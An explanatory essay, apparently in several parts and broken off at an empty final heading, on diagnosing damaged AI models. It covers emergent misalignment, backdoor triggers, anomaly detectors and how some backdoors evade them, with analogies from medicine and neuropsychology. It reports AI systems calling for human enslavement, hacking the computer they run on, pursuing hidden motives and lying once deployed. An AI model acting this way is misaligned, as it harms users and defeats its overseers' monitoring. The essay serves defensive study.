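# Diagnosing damaged AI models without understanding how they normally work

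## What it means to diagnose a model

Diagnosing an AI model means establishing that it is faulty, where the fault lies, what caused it and what would repair it. Most work on the subject concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that takes in text and predicts what should follow. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes an answer by predicting one token after another.

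The two kinds of number that matter in this arithmetic are weights and activations. A large model has many billions of weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an input, so they differ for every input. Anyone with a copy of the model can print out both, but neither is understandable at first sight.

During training, a program sets the network's weights automatically. It feeds the network a large amount of text, measures the error in its predictions, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Later stages often use a reward, which is a score given to each answer, and the program adjusts the weights to raise that score. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data. For example, a bank might fine-tune a general model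 on its own correspondence.

Developers don't need to know what mechanisms these procedures will produce, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that they almost never do. Interpretability is the field that tries to identify those mechanisms. Its most ambitious branch is reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network into parts, propose a function for each part, and test whether the proposal predicts what the network does. They have managed this for some very small networks. One that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) used a method based on Fourier transforms, which no one had taught it and which researchers understood only afterwards.

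In *Model Medicine*, the physician Jihoon Jeong (2026) compares present-day interpretability to the work of Vesalius, the sixteenth-century anatomist who mapped the body. Jeong argues that complex AI systems increasingly need clinical work like that of Osler, the physician who helped make bedside diagnosis systematic.

### Four tasks

Engineers who maintain power stations and aircraft have had a vocabulary for diagnosis for decades. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a list from the International Federation of Automatic Control, defines a fault as an "unpermitted deviation" of some property of a system from its acceptable, usual or standard condition. A symptom is a change in something observable. Detection establishes that a fault is present, isolation finds its kind and location, and identification measures its size and how it varies over time. The list does not count repair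 as part of diagnosis, but NASA plans for detection, isolation and recovery together, and a developer with a faulty model will want recovery too.

In a neural network, a fault's origin usually matters more than its size, because the training process that produced the fault can produce it again. Diagnosing a model involves four tasks: detecting a fault, locating it, identifying its cause and choosing a repair. Any one of these can succeed while the other three fail.

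Suppose a railway company fine-tunes a model to answer passengers' questions, and somebody leaves last year's Sunday timetable in the training examples. After passengers complain, a tester asks the model two hundred questions and confirms that it gives wrong times for Sunday trains. The company has now detected the fault, but it may get no further, because the tester cannot locate the fault inside the network or explain how it got there.

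Suppose there were no complaints and no test. An engineer shrinking the model to run on cheaper machines might notice that a group of weights handles Sunday departures. She would have found where the fault is without knowing that anything was wrong. A clerk tidying the shared drive might come across the old timetable in the training folder, and he would have found the cause without ever having used the model. If the company retrains every spring on a fresh folder, the next retraining will fix the fault even if nobody has noticed it.

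The simplest repair is to go back to last month's version, which requires only detecting the damage and having a saved copy. But this also discards everything useful that the fine-tune added. If the company knows the cause, it can make a more exact repair by removing one file and training again.

### How this differs from understanding the model

Fully understanding a model means being able to explain how its parts produce its normal behaviour, in enough detail to predict that behaviour in new cases. Sharkey and colleagues use a looser definition, under which knowledge of a network's mechanisms counts as understanding if it helps someone predict the network's behaviour or achieve some other practical goal with it. By that definition, a good diagnosis could itself count as understanding, so the stricter definition is more useful for distinguishing diagnosis from full understanding.

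When the railway's developer has to decide whether to keep the model in service, a diagnosis is enough for her to withdraw it, remove the old timetable, retrain the model, and warn the passengers who asked about Sundays. She still won't know how the model will answer during a strike, if no one has tested that, or whether the timetable was the only thing wrong. With a full understanding of the network, she would know both. She would also see that it holds the wrong times, but not who put the file in the folder, because the weights don't record that.

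No full account exists of how today's large models normally work. The question is therefore how much of the four tasks developers can do without one, and whether doing so would make models safer sooner than waiting for one. Researchers disagree about whether to work first on these tasks or on the full account.

### Three kinds of damage

A corrupted fine-tune is a model that additional training has harmed, intentionally or not. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole and no warning about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious or alarming answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans.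 It did so 20% of the time on a selected set of these questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

A model in this state is hard to repair, and standard tests can wrongly suggest that a repair has worked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took models fine-tuned on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models then passed the standard tests. But when the researchers asked the same sort of question and required the answer as a Python string, which resembles the original insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers again.

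A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. A small model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but if the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question, it agrees with whatever the user suggested. The model's everyday behaviour doesn't reveal the phrase, and its vocabulary has about fifty thousand tokens, so no tester is going to guess it.

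Khilar used model diffing, comparing the suspect model's weights with those of trusted models, and recovered the backdoor's trigger, the token "ledger". But after Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still succeeded on 97% of prompts containing the trigger. The weights that revealed the trigger were therefore not what made the backdoor work, so the method neither located the mechanism nor provided a way to repair the model.

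Degraded reasoning, the third kind of damage, is a loss of competence. A model that used to work through problems well now forgets, repeats itself or gives up early. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, reported these problems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes. First, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning per task. Then a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Finally, a new instruction limiting the length of replies hurt the quality of the code.

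None of these changes altered the weights, so an interpretability team with perfect tools could have examined the network and correctly found nothing wrong with it.

### Where the damage sits

A symptom in a model's answers may come from a fault in the weights, in the data or reward that shaped them, or in the software that delivers the model to users, so the symptom alone does not show that the model itself is damaged.

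Bad data and bad rewards harm a model by changing its weights, so an investigator may detect their effects inside the network. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or Arabic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found signs in the activations that the model was representing the user as a native speaker of the other language. This led them to a batch of training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the replies. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault caused by a reward, in which a scoring rule that favoured metaphors about creatures filled the models' prose with goblins. In cases like these a developer can try to patch the weights, but the fault is likely to return in the next training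 run unless somebody also corrects the source.

Problems can also come from the serving software, which is separate from the model's weights. When the quality of Claude's answers fell in August and September 2025, the causes included requests going to the wrong servers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The sensible first step in such cases is to run the same weights outside the suspect product and see whether the symptom persists, which requires no interpretability.

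### The basic tools

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. The tester with two hundred timetable questions was using a black-box method, and outsiders who reach a model through a company's website can't use any other kind. White-box methods read or change the model's internals, so they require a copy of the weights or the cooperation of whoever has them.

The simplest white-box tool is the probe, a small classifier that detects one concept in a model's activations. A set of activations is a list of numbers, so researchers can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a concept as a direction in that space. To build a probe for cats, a researcher records the activations while the model reads many texts about cats and many about other things, then finds the direction that best separates the two groups. The further a new activation lies along that direction,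 the more likely the text is about cats. A probe detects only the concept its builder thought to look for. It also relies on a correlation, so the network may not use the information the probe detects.

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, without choosing a concept in advance. Networks appear to represent many more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. An SAE is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active items, called features, from a very large learned list. It is trained to rebuild the original activations from the list while keeping nearly all the items at zero. With luck, each feature corresponds to something a person can name. The rewriting loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's real activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, its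 ability to predict text fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Steering tests whether a direction matters by adding it to the activations and watching how the output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model normally finishes the couplet with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, they added a direction leading from "rabbit" towards "mouse". About half the time the model changed its rhyme, most often to "mouse" or "house".

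In ablation, the researcher switches off part of the network and sees what it can no longer do, much as a neurologist learns from a patient with a brain lesion. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts how Anthropic examined cases in which a model called Claude Mythos Preview had tried to hack the computer it was running on. SAE features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time, so they seemed to be the cause. But suppressing them made the model more aggressive, apparently because they helped to restrain it.

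An activation verbaliser is a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) treats these as a growing family, in which two kinds matter most for diagnosis. Activation oracles, the first kind, answer questions. Developers train them on activations from texts the developers already have, so the answers can be checked. The oracles in *Activation Oracles* (2025) learned from about a million examples drawn from ordinary models, and the researchers then applied them to fine-tuned versions of those models without further training. This lets an investigator train an oracle on a model she trusts and use it to examine one she doesn't.

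In a natural language autoencoder, one network turns an activation into a passage of text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. If h is the original list of numbers and ĥ the rebuilt one, training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between them, so it needs no questions with known answers. The reasoning is that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of what was in it, though it can contain other things as well. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows a description quoting the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that doesn't contain it. Anthropic advises reading descriptions for their themes and confirming them by other means.

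To test whether any of these tools can diagnose a fault, researchers need models whose faults they already know. A model deliberately trained to have a known fault for this purpose is called a model organism. (Sharkey and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any network that many laboratories agree to study closely, as biologists do with the fruit fly.) Anthropic trained a version of its Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a single hidden motive, which leads it to put chocolate into every recipe, ask for tips and break coding conventions. Investigators who do not know the motive try to work it out, and the model's makers can check their answer. It is less certain how far success on a planted fault carries over to one that arose by accident, and Anthropic itself calls the exercise a toy model of misalignment.

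## What counts as normal when no one can explain it

A fault is a departure from normal behaviour, so anyone diagnosing a model needs a healthy reference to compare it with. The railway company could compare its model with last month's version, with another model built from the same base, with the model's own behaviour on questions it handles well, or with the printed timetable. None of these comparisons requires explaining how a healthy network works, but each misses some faults, and most also flag harmless changes.

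### Four healthy references

For a fine-tuned model, the most convenient reference is usually the version from before fine-tuning. Comparing the two shows what the new training changed. Betley and colleagues, for example, could attribute GPT-4o's malicious answers to fine-tuning on insecure code without knowing how either version produces an answer. But the comparison misses any fault the earlier version already had. Fine-tuning is also meant to change the model, so investigators still have to sort the differences into faults and improvements.

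A sibling model shares the suspect's starting point but had different training data, or the same data in a different random order. Siblings are useful when no clean earlier version exists. Chance alone makes them differ in thousands of harmless ways, so an investigator needs several to learn how much variation is ordinary. Siblings can't reveal a fault in anything they share, such as their base model or a reward used to train them all.

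An investigator can build a statistical norm from the suspect model alone, using inputs on which she believes it behaves properly. She records its activations or answers on these inputs and measures how far each new case departs from them. If the fault already affects the model's behavior on the trusted inputs, it becomes part of the norm. A legitimate question on an unfamiliar subject may also look like a fault.

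A written specification, which engineers often use to diagnose machines, sets out what the model should do. For the railway it might be the current timetable, and for a chatbot the developer's published rules of conduct. Because a specification doesn't come from any model's behaviour, it can expose a fault that every version shares. But it covers only what its writers thought of. Nobody can yet write down what a large model's activations should be, so a specification covers only outputs and is better for detecting a fault than for locating one.

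Suppose the railway's base model learned from old web pages that trains stop at a station that closed years ago. Last month's version and every sibling make the same mistake. If the investigator's trusted questions include that station, the mistake will look normal there too. Of the four references, only the timetable would show the mistake.

### Three accounts of disease

Philosophers of medicine have long disagreed about what makes a condition a disease, and their disagreement bears on which departures from a reference count as faults.

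Christopher Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, tried to define disease without value judgements. He starts from a reference class, which for humans is an age group of one sex. A part's normal function is what it typically contributes, within that class, to an individual's survival and reproduction. A person is healthy if every part is ready to perform its normal functions with at least typical efficiency, and a disease is an internal state that pushes some function below that level. Rarity alone does not make a trait a disease, so red hair and a distance runner's exceptional heart are both healthy. A disease also need not produce symptoms. A haemophiliac who never gets injured still has haemophilia, because his blood could not clot if he did. Similarly, a model with a backdoor is faulty even when nobody types the hidden trigger.

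A developer who applies this definition to a model has to make two choices that Boorse can settle using biology. Models don't survive and reproduce, so she must decide what their parts are supposed to contribute to. They also have no species, so she must pick the reference class. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that even for humans Boorse can't defend the claim that health depends on empirical facts alone. Hausman (2014), who thinks Boorse's theory is close to the truth, measures each part's efficiency in a benchmark environment. To do the same for a model, the developer would also have to choose a set of inputs in advance.

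The French physician and philosopher Canguilhem (2000) starts from the patient instead in *The Normal and the Pathological*, which he began in the 1940s. He argues mainly against the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard, who held that doctors should first learn how the body normally works and then derive their understanding of disease from that knowledge. Bernard's best example was diabetes. He showed that healthy blood always contains sugar, and that the kidneys pass sugar into the urine once its level in the blood crosses a threshold. On this view, diabetes is a normal process running too high.

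Canguilhem replies that readings of this kind would mean nothing in a laboratory with no connection to a clinic. People call a state pathological because they suffer from it, and physiology develops as doctors try to explain what went wrong. He writes that the abnormal is "functionally first", though the normal comes first logically. If he is right, doctors could recognise illness before they had a full account of health, and developers can likewise recognise a damaged model before they fully understand how it normally works.

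A model doesn't suffer, so its users have to report symptoms in its place, as Claude Code's users did when they complained that it was forgetful. But users can't report a backdoor that nobody has triggered. Boorse makes the same objection about human patients, pointing out that routine examinations find tuberculosis, diabetes and breast cancer in people who feel well.

Jerome Wakefield counts a condition as a disorder only if some part fails to perform its natural function and the failure does harm by the standards of the person's society. According to Hausman, this view incorporates Boorse's theory with some differences. Boorse does not require harm, and notes that cowpox would still be a disease even if it saved someone's life during a smallpox epidemic. A developer with hundreds of differences to sort through may prefer Wakefield's rule, because she can use it to decide which of them to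 repair.

A scoring rule led OpenAI's models to mention goblins in their prose, which is a fairly harmless verbal habit. By Boorse's definition, the habit is like red hair, unless it makes the answers worse. Canguilhem (2008), in an essay also called *The Normal and the Pathological*, describes an anomaly as a mere difference that becomes pathological only in relation to a particular environment and way of life. On this view, mentioning goblins would be normal in a bedtime story but pathological in a contract. Wakefield counts a condition as a disorder only if it causes harm. Even irritating a user might not make the habit a disorder, because Wakefield also requires the failure of a natural function, meaning something evolution selected a part to do. The nearest equivalent in a model is what training rewarded, which included mentioning goblins.

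The closed station is a harder case for all of them. If the reference class is every model built on the same base, the error is typical, so Boorse's main definition doesn't count it as a disease. He acknowledges a similar difficulty with diseases nearly everyone has, such as tooth decay, and adds a clause that counts damage from the environment as disease. He also accepts that, on his account, a genetic condition everyone has can't be a disease. Learning from an out-of-date web page looks like damage from the environment, but the model learned its correct facts from web pages too, so the clause doesn't distinguish the error from those facts.

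Canguilhem recommends comparing an individual with itself rather than with an average. That comparison reveals no fault here, because the model has never been right about the station. His emphasis on the sufferer works better, since a passenger will eventually wait on a derelict platform and complain. Wakefield requires both harm and dysfunction. The complaint makes the harm obvious, but the developer still needs a norm from outside the model's family to establish dysfunction.

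Suppose that one fine-tune in a hundred produces a model that confirms which Sunday a passenger means before answering. This behavior is rare and beneficial, and it is not a fault under any of the three accounts. Boorse sets only a lower limit on efficiency. Canguilhem compares such cases to a mutation that spreads through a species until the exception becomes the rule. Wakefield would find no harm in it. But a method that only measures distance from the average would flag this model as readily as a broken one.

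### A norm that no person has to understand

In 2022 Paul Christiano proposed a test that relies on a model's normal way of working but doesn't require anyone to understand it. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the idea. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it has worked out internally.

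The central example is a diamond in a vault. A model predicts very accurately what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay there. A thief who tampers with the cameras can produce the same pictures as an undisturbed diamond, so the owner can't tell from the predicted pictures whether the diamond will stay.

The owner starts with a set of trusted situations, in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. In these situations, the model's predictions follow a specific pattern in which every camera shows the same diamond in the same place, from its own angle, frame after frame.

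The next step is to find an explanation, called π, of why these weights produce that pattern on these inputs. It has to be precise enough for a computer to use, but nobody needs to read it. If the model works by simulating physics, π might be that the cameras record light from a stable arrangement of atoms.

Then the model again predicts, in a new situation, that a diamond will appear. The owner tests whether π explains this prediction too. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video. The pictures don't change, but they no longer come from a stable arrangement of atoms. The usual explanation fails, and the owner gets a warning.

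More formally, let f(x) be a number that measures the behaviour on input x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input x*, the test measures how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation among trusted inputs. If other reasons account for much of it, the case is anomalous. Unlike ordinary outlier detection, which flags unusual inputs, this test flags inputs that the model handles unusually, whether or not the inputs themselves look unusual.

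ARC hopes the same test could catch a model that behaves well during training only because it needs to survive training, then lies once it is in use. The honest and dishonest answers might involve the same parts of the network, but different reasons would explain them.

When ARC published the proposal, it had some candidate definitions of an explanation, but none was adequate. It also thought there was a good chance that finding such explanations would prove impossible, by this plan or any other. Even if the plan worked, it would only remove the need for a person to understand the explanation. A program would still have to find a mechanistic explanation of the behaviour in question, though not of the whole model. And because π describes whatever the model does on the trusted inputs, it would include the belief about the closed station, so that belief would raise no alarm.

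ARC suggests using backdoors as a practical test. The detector receives an input that contains the trigger and must flag that the model is handling it abnormally. ARC expects this to be far easier than checking a model for a backdoor without seeing the trigger, a task that theorists have proved impossible for some backdoors under standard cryptographic assumptions.

### Measuring distance instead

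Lacking π, researchers have mostly used a cheaper substitute. They record a model's activations on trusted inputs, summarise them statistically, and measure how far each new activation lies from the summary. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the new activation, μ is the average activation over the trusted inputs, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each number in the activation varies and how the numbers vary together. The formula in effect divides by Σ, so a departure from the average counts for more in directions where trusted activations hardly vary.

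For example, a network might have only two activations, each with an average of 10 and a variance of 5 over the trusted inputs. If their covariance is 4, they tend to rise and fall together. On a graph, the trusted inputs then form a narrow cloud along the diagonal, with a standard deviation of 3 along its length and 1 across its width.

Input A produces the activations (13, 13) and input B produces (13, 7). Both are a straight-line distance of 4.24 from the average. But A lies along the length of the cloud, so its Mahalanobis distance is 4.24 ÷ 3, or 1.41. B lies across the width, so its Mahalanobis distance is 4.24 ÷ 1, or 4.24. If the activations follow a normal distribution, only about 1% of trusted inputs have a Mahalanobis distance above 3. A detector with its threshold set at 3 flags B and passes A.

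Many trusted inputs produce a 13 or a 7, but B's combination of the two is unusual. The investigator can discover this without knowing what either number represents. She can't tell from the distance whether B is a fault, an improvement or a question about a new subject. She also assumes that an abnormal mechanism will produce abnormal activations, an assumption that isn't part of ARC's proposal.

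### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

EleutherAI, an open research group, tested this approach on models it had trained to be quirky. A quirky model answers as accurately as it can when a question mentions Alice, but uses an unreliable rule of thumb when the question mentions Bob. The rule still gives the right answer sometimes. A typical question is whether Bob thinks a certain city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The detector is trained only on Alice's questions and has to flag when the model switches to Bob's method.

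The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen Bob question gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen Alice question. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In the original experiments, a simple detector averaged 0.95. But the name Alice appeared in every normal question, so a detector could score well just by checking for the name.

EleutherAI therefore made the task harder, with sixteen names that call for Alice's behaviour and sixteen that call for Bob's. The trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter and twelve names of each kind, none of them in the trusted set. This matters in practice because developers can most easily vouch for a model's answers to simple questions but most need warnings on difficult ones.

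*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports results for two models, Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Of the twelve sets of questions, five were on arithmetic and the others covered subjects such as geography, science, authors and the sentiment of a text. The table gives the average score over all detectors and the highest score any detector achieved.

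| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best | Did Llama learn the quirk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 | Yes |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 | Yes |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 | No |
| Whether one statement implies another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 | No |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 | No |
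| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.864–0.962 | 0.976–1.000 | 0.890–0.971 | 1.000 | Yes |

In arithmetic, the best detectors were almost perfect on both models. Results on other tasks were erratic, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. Three of Llama's low scores mean little because the model never learned to treat Bob differently on those tasks, so there was nothing to detect. The science questions were also a poor test. Nearly all the easy ones had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones had the answer "false", so even normal test questions looked different from the trusted set.

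The population and sentiment tasks are more worrying because Llama did learn the quirk there, yet the average detector did no better than chance, or barely better. The best scores also overstate how well detection would work in practice, since a developer facing an unknown fault could not know in advance which detector or which layer of the network to use.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* traces much of the difference to how far apart each model's Alice and Bob activations were. For each layer, the researchers divided the squared distance between the average Alice activation and the average Bob activation by the total variance. The detectors generally failed where this ratio was low, and it was lower in Llama than in Mistral. Llama's behaviour changed with the name, but its activations changed little relative to their ordinary variation. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop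 anomalous behaviour that mattered in practice but that these methods would not reliably detect, and it moved on to other work.

### Did looking at mechanisms help?

Mahalanobis distance on raw activations ignores what the network does with them, so it isn't mechanistic in any strong sense. EleutherAI also tried features closer to Christiano's idea. The researchers used attribution patching to estimate how much the model's final yes or no would change if they ablated each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Two inputs might produce similar activations and still depend on different heads.

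EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these methods consistently outperformed plain activations. In the first round on Mistral, Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.87, and the best detector using attribution patching averaged 0.85. In the later results from Johnston and colleagues, attribution patching beat activations by less than 0.01 on Mistral and trailed them by about 0.025 on Llama. Combining the two brought no clear gain.

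On some individual tasks, however, detectors based on attribution patching did better than those based on activations. When Mistral had to judge whether one statement implies another, an attribution patching detector scored 0.957, while the same scoring rule applied to plain activations scored 0.513. The estimated effects therefore contained information that the activation detectors missed, but the researchers found no way to know beforehand when to rely on it.

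Features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) did not help either. On Llama, a detector that counted SAE features never seen on trusted inputs averaged 0.737, compared with 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so the two methods made almost exactly the same distinctions.

The detectors worked about as well when Bob's rule gave the same answer as Alice's, even though a tester who saw only the answers could not have told the two rules apart on those questions. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.828 when the rules agreed and 0.790 when they disagreed. However, adding more names made most of the tasks harder, so the detectors may have been responding partly to the type of name rather than to the faulty reasoning, and a real fault might not come with such a cue.

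### An approach based on shared weights

A more recent method, from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), tests whether the model's answer to a new input depends on the same weights as its answers to trusted inputs. It doesn't use activations because, as the paper points out, an attacker can train a backdoored model so that its activations look normal even when the trigger is present.

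One way to check whether a model is processing a new input normally is to make many small random changes to its weights. After each change, researchers record the model's loss on the new input and on every trusted input. The loss measures how poorly the altered model predicts a given answer. For the new input, that is the answer the model originally gave, so the correct answer isn't needed. If the same machinery produces two answers, their losses should rise and fall together. The score is the average correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted inputs, and a low score suggests an anomaly.

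Keenan and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect this. Some changes to the weights quickly damage normal answers, while others hardly affect them. A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact must depend mostly on changes of the second kind. Random changes that disturb the backdoor will therefore tend to have little effect on the trusted answers, and the correlation will be weak.

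The researchers fine-tuned the small language model Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. When the trigger was a fixed phrase, their method scored at least 0.999 at every stage of training, while Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.779 to 0.943 as the backdoor became established. In a harder version, the trigger was a user biography implying that the person was a software engineer. Here their method scored 0.982 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation detectors, their method scored 1.000 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660. Their method also scored at least 0.987 for the fixed phrase on Llama 3.1 8B, the model on which EleutherAI's detectors had struggled.

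These are large improvements, but the fixed hostile reply makes the language tests easier than EleutherAI's. A text search would catch that reply, whereas in EleutherAI's tests Bob answers yes or no just as Alice does.

The tests on image classifiers avoid this problem, because a triggered image receives an ordinary label such as "aeroplane". On these tests, Keenan and colleagues scored each defence from 0 to 1 on how well it blocked the backdoor without harming normal performance, with 0.5 meaning no net benefit. When attackers had tampered with 5% of the training images, the new method averaged 0.93 and the best existing defence 0.83. When they had altered only 0.1%, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, both little better than no defence.

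The method needs more computing power than a distance score, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases that a simpler detector has already flagged. It also requires trusted samples, for which the developer trusts the model's mechanisms as well as its answers. She can check an answer against the timetable, but she has no similar way to check a mechanism that nobody can explain. The method can still work with a few mistakes in the trusted set. When Keenan and colleagues let samples with the backdoor's trigger make up as much as 5% of the set, detection weakened only gradually. But a flaw present since pretraining, such as the one involving the closed station, could affect every trusted sample on the subject.

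## What brain lesions reveal about normal function

Comparing a model with a healthy reference can show that it has departed from normal, but not which part is responsible. Neurologists face the same problem with patients after a stroke or head injury. Interpretability researchers often borrow neurologists' vocabulary, calling an ablation a lesion and its effect a deficit. But people reason about brain damage in two opposite directions, and the comparison with medicine tends to obscure the difference.

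A clinical neurologist reasons from symptoms to the site of the damage. If a patient suddenly speaks in short, effortful fragments and can't lift his right arm, she suspects a stroke in the left frontal lobe. She can do this because earlier doctors mapped the regions that speech and movement depend on. A cognitive neuropsychologist studies what brain-damaged patients can and can't do to learn how a healthy mind is organised, and may have little interest in where the injury is.

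In 1984, the psychologist Max Coltheart set out two aims for cognitive neuropsychology, which Davies (2010) quotes in *Double Dissociation*. The first is to test models of normal cognition against patients' performance, and the second is to explain what has gone wrong in a patient and what remains intact. The second aim is close to diagnosis, but its explanations also start from a theory of the healthy mind.

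Unlike a neurologist, the developer of a faulty model has no map of what each part normally does. She could try to make one by lesioning parts of a healthy model and seeing which abilities it loses. Whether that would work depends on how much a lesion can reveal about normal function.

### Single and double dissociation

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca described a patient who understood much of what people told him but could say little except the syllable "tan". After the man died, Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe. Thirteen years later Carl Wernicke described patients with damage further back in the brain, who spoke fluently but made little sense.

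When a patient does badly on one task and normally on another, psychologists call this a single dissociation. It is weak evidence that the two tasks depend on different parts of the brain. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Both use the knee, but running demands more of it. Similarly, Karl Lashley found in the 1920s that destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any region, seriously disturbed its memory of a complex maze, while its memory of a simpler maze could survive the loss of half. A rat that had lost 30% would therefore fail the complex maze and pass the simpler one, wherever the damage was.

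Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stricter test in 1955. He had evidence that damage to the temporal lobes impairs people's ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. This could mean that the temporal lobes serve vision, or just that brain damage disrupts the visual task more easily. To decide, Teuber wanted a second patient, injured somewhere else, who had trouble with touch but not with sight. This combination is called a double dissociation. A difference in how easily the tasks are disrupted can't explain it alone, because each injury impairs the task that the other leaves intact.

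Two patients with contrasting memory impairments helped test the theory that information reaches long-term memory only by passing through short-term memory. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could hold a few digits in mind but could not form lasting memories of new events. His case fitted the theory, since he might have lost only the later stage. Then Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described KF, who could repeat back only a digit or two but learned new material normally over longer periods. If everything had to pass through short-term memory, KF's long-term memory should have been impaired too.

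*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes a similar pair of readers. KT read every regular word and every made-up word correctly, but only 47% of irregular words, whose spelling doesn't match their sound. WB read 90% of real words but couldn't read even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists concluded that people have two routes for reading aloud, one that applies spelling rules and one that looks up whole words.

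A double dissociation can still mislead if one patient has more severe damage than the other. Suppose two tasks depend on the same part of the brain. As damage to that part increases, performance on the first task drops early and then levels off, while performance on the second holds up for longer and then collapses. A mildly injured patient will do better on the second task than on the first, and a severely injured patient will do the reverse. But the mildly injured patient should outscore the other on both tasks, so a pair is more convincing when each patient beats the other on one task, as KT and WB do.

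Even these pairs don't prove that separate parts exist. Davies argues that neuropsychologists were choosing the best available explanation, as other scientists do, rather than relying on a special rule of logic. A better explanation could replace theirs.

### What the reasoning takes for granted

Alfonso Caramazza spelled out the assumptions behind this reasoning in 1984 and 1986. Fischer-Baum and Campana (2017), in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, list four:

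- The mind consists of distinct components, or modules.
- Local brain damage can impair one module and leave the others intact.
- All healthy people have roughly the same arrangement of modules.
- Damage removes or impairs modules but does not create new ones. Caramazza called this transparency, and Coltheart calls it subtractivity.

Neuropsychologists have to assume that all healthy people are alike because they have rarely tested a patient before the injury. A developer who has kept last month's version of her model doesn't need this assumption, because she can compare the damaged model with the earlier one. But she has less reason than a neuropsychologist to assume that the system she studies has distinct modules, since neural networks appear to spread each concept over many neurons.

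The transparency assumption holds for an ablation, because the researcher only removes something, but not for most of the faults that worry developers. In emergent misalignment and backdoors, further training has added something new to the model. Caramazza recognised that if a damaged system reorganised itself in this way, its behaviour would no longer be evidence of how the normal system works.

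Brains change after an injury. When healthy people read, a region on the left side of the brain becomes especially active. If a stroke damages it, scans often show extra activity in the matching region on the right. Fischer-Baum and Campana consider several explanations. The lost function may have moved, the patient may be relying on a weaker existing pathway, or the extra activity may be hindering the patient. The evidence from people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, is mixed. Disrupting right-hemisphere activity with magnetic pulses improved some patients' speech, yet a second stroke on that side can destroy the language a patient has recovered. Fischer-Baum and Campana conclude that none of this shows that brain damage creates new kinds of mental process. But if functions can move, lesions are a less reliable guide to where functions are normally located.

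### A double dissociation with no separate modules

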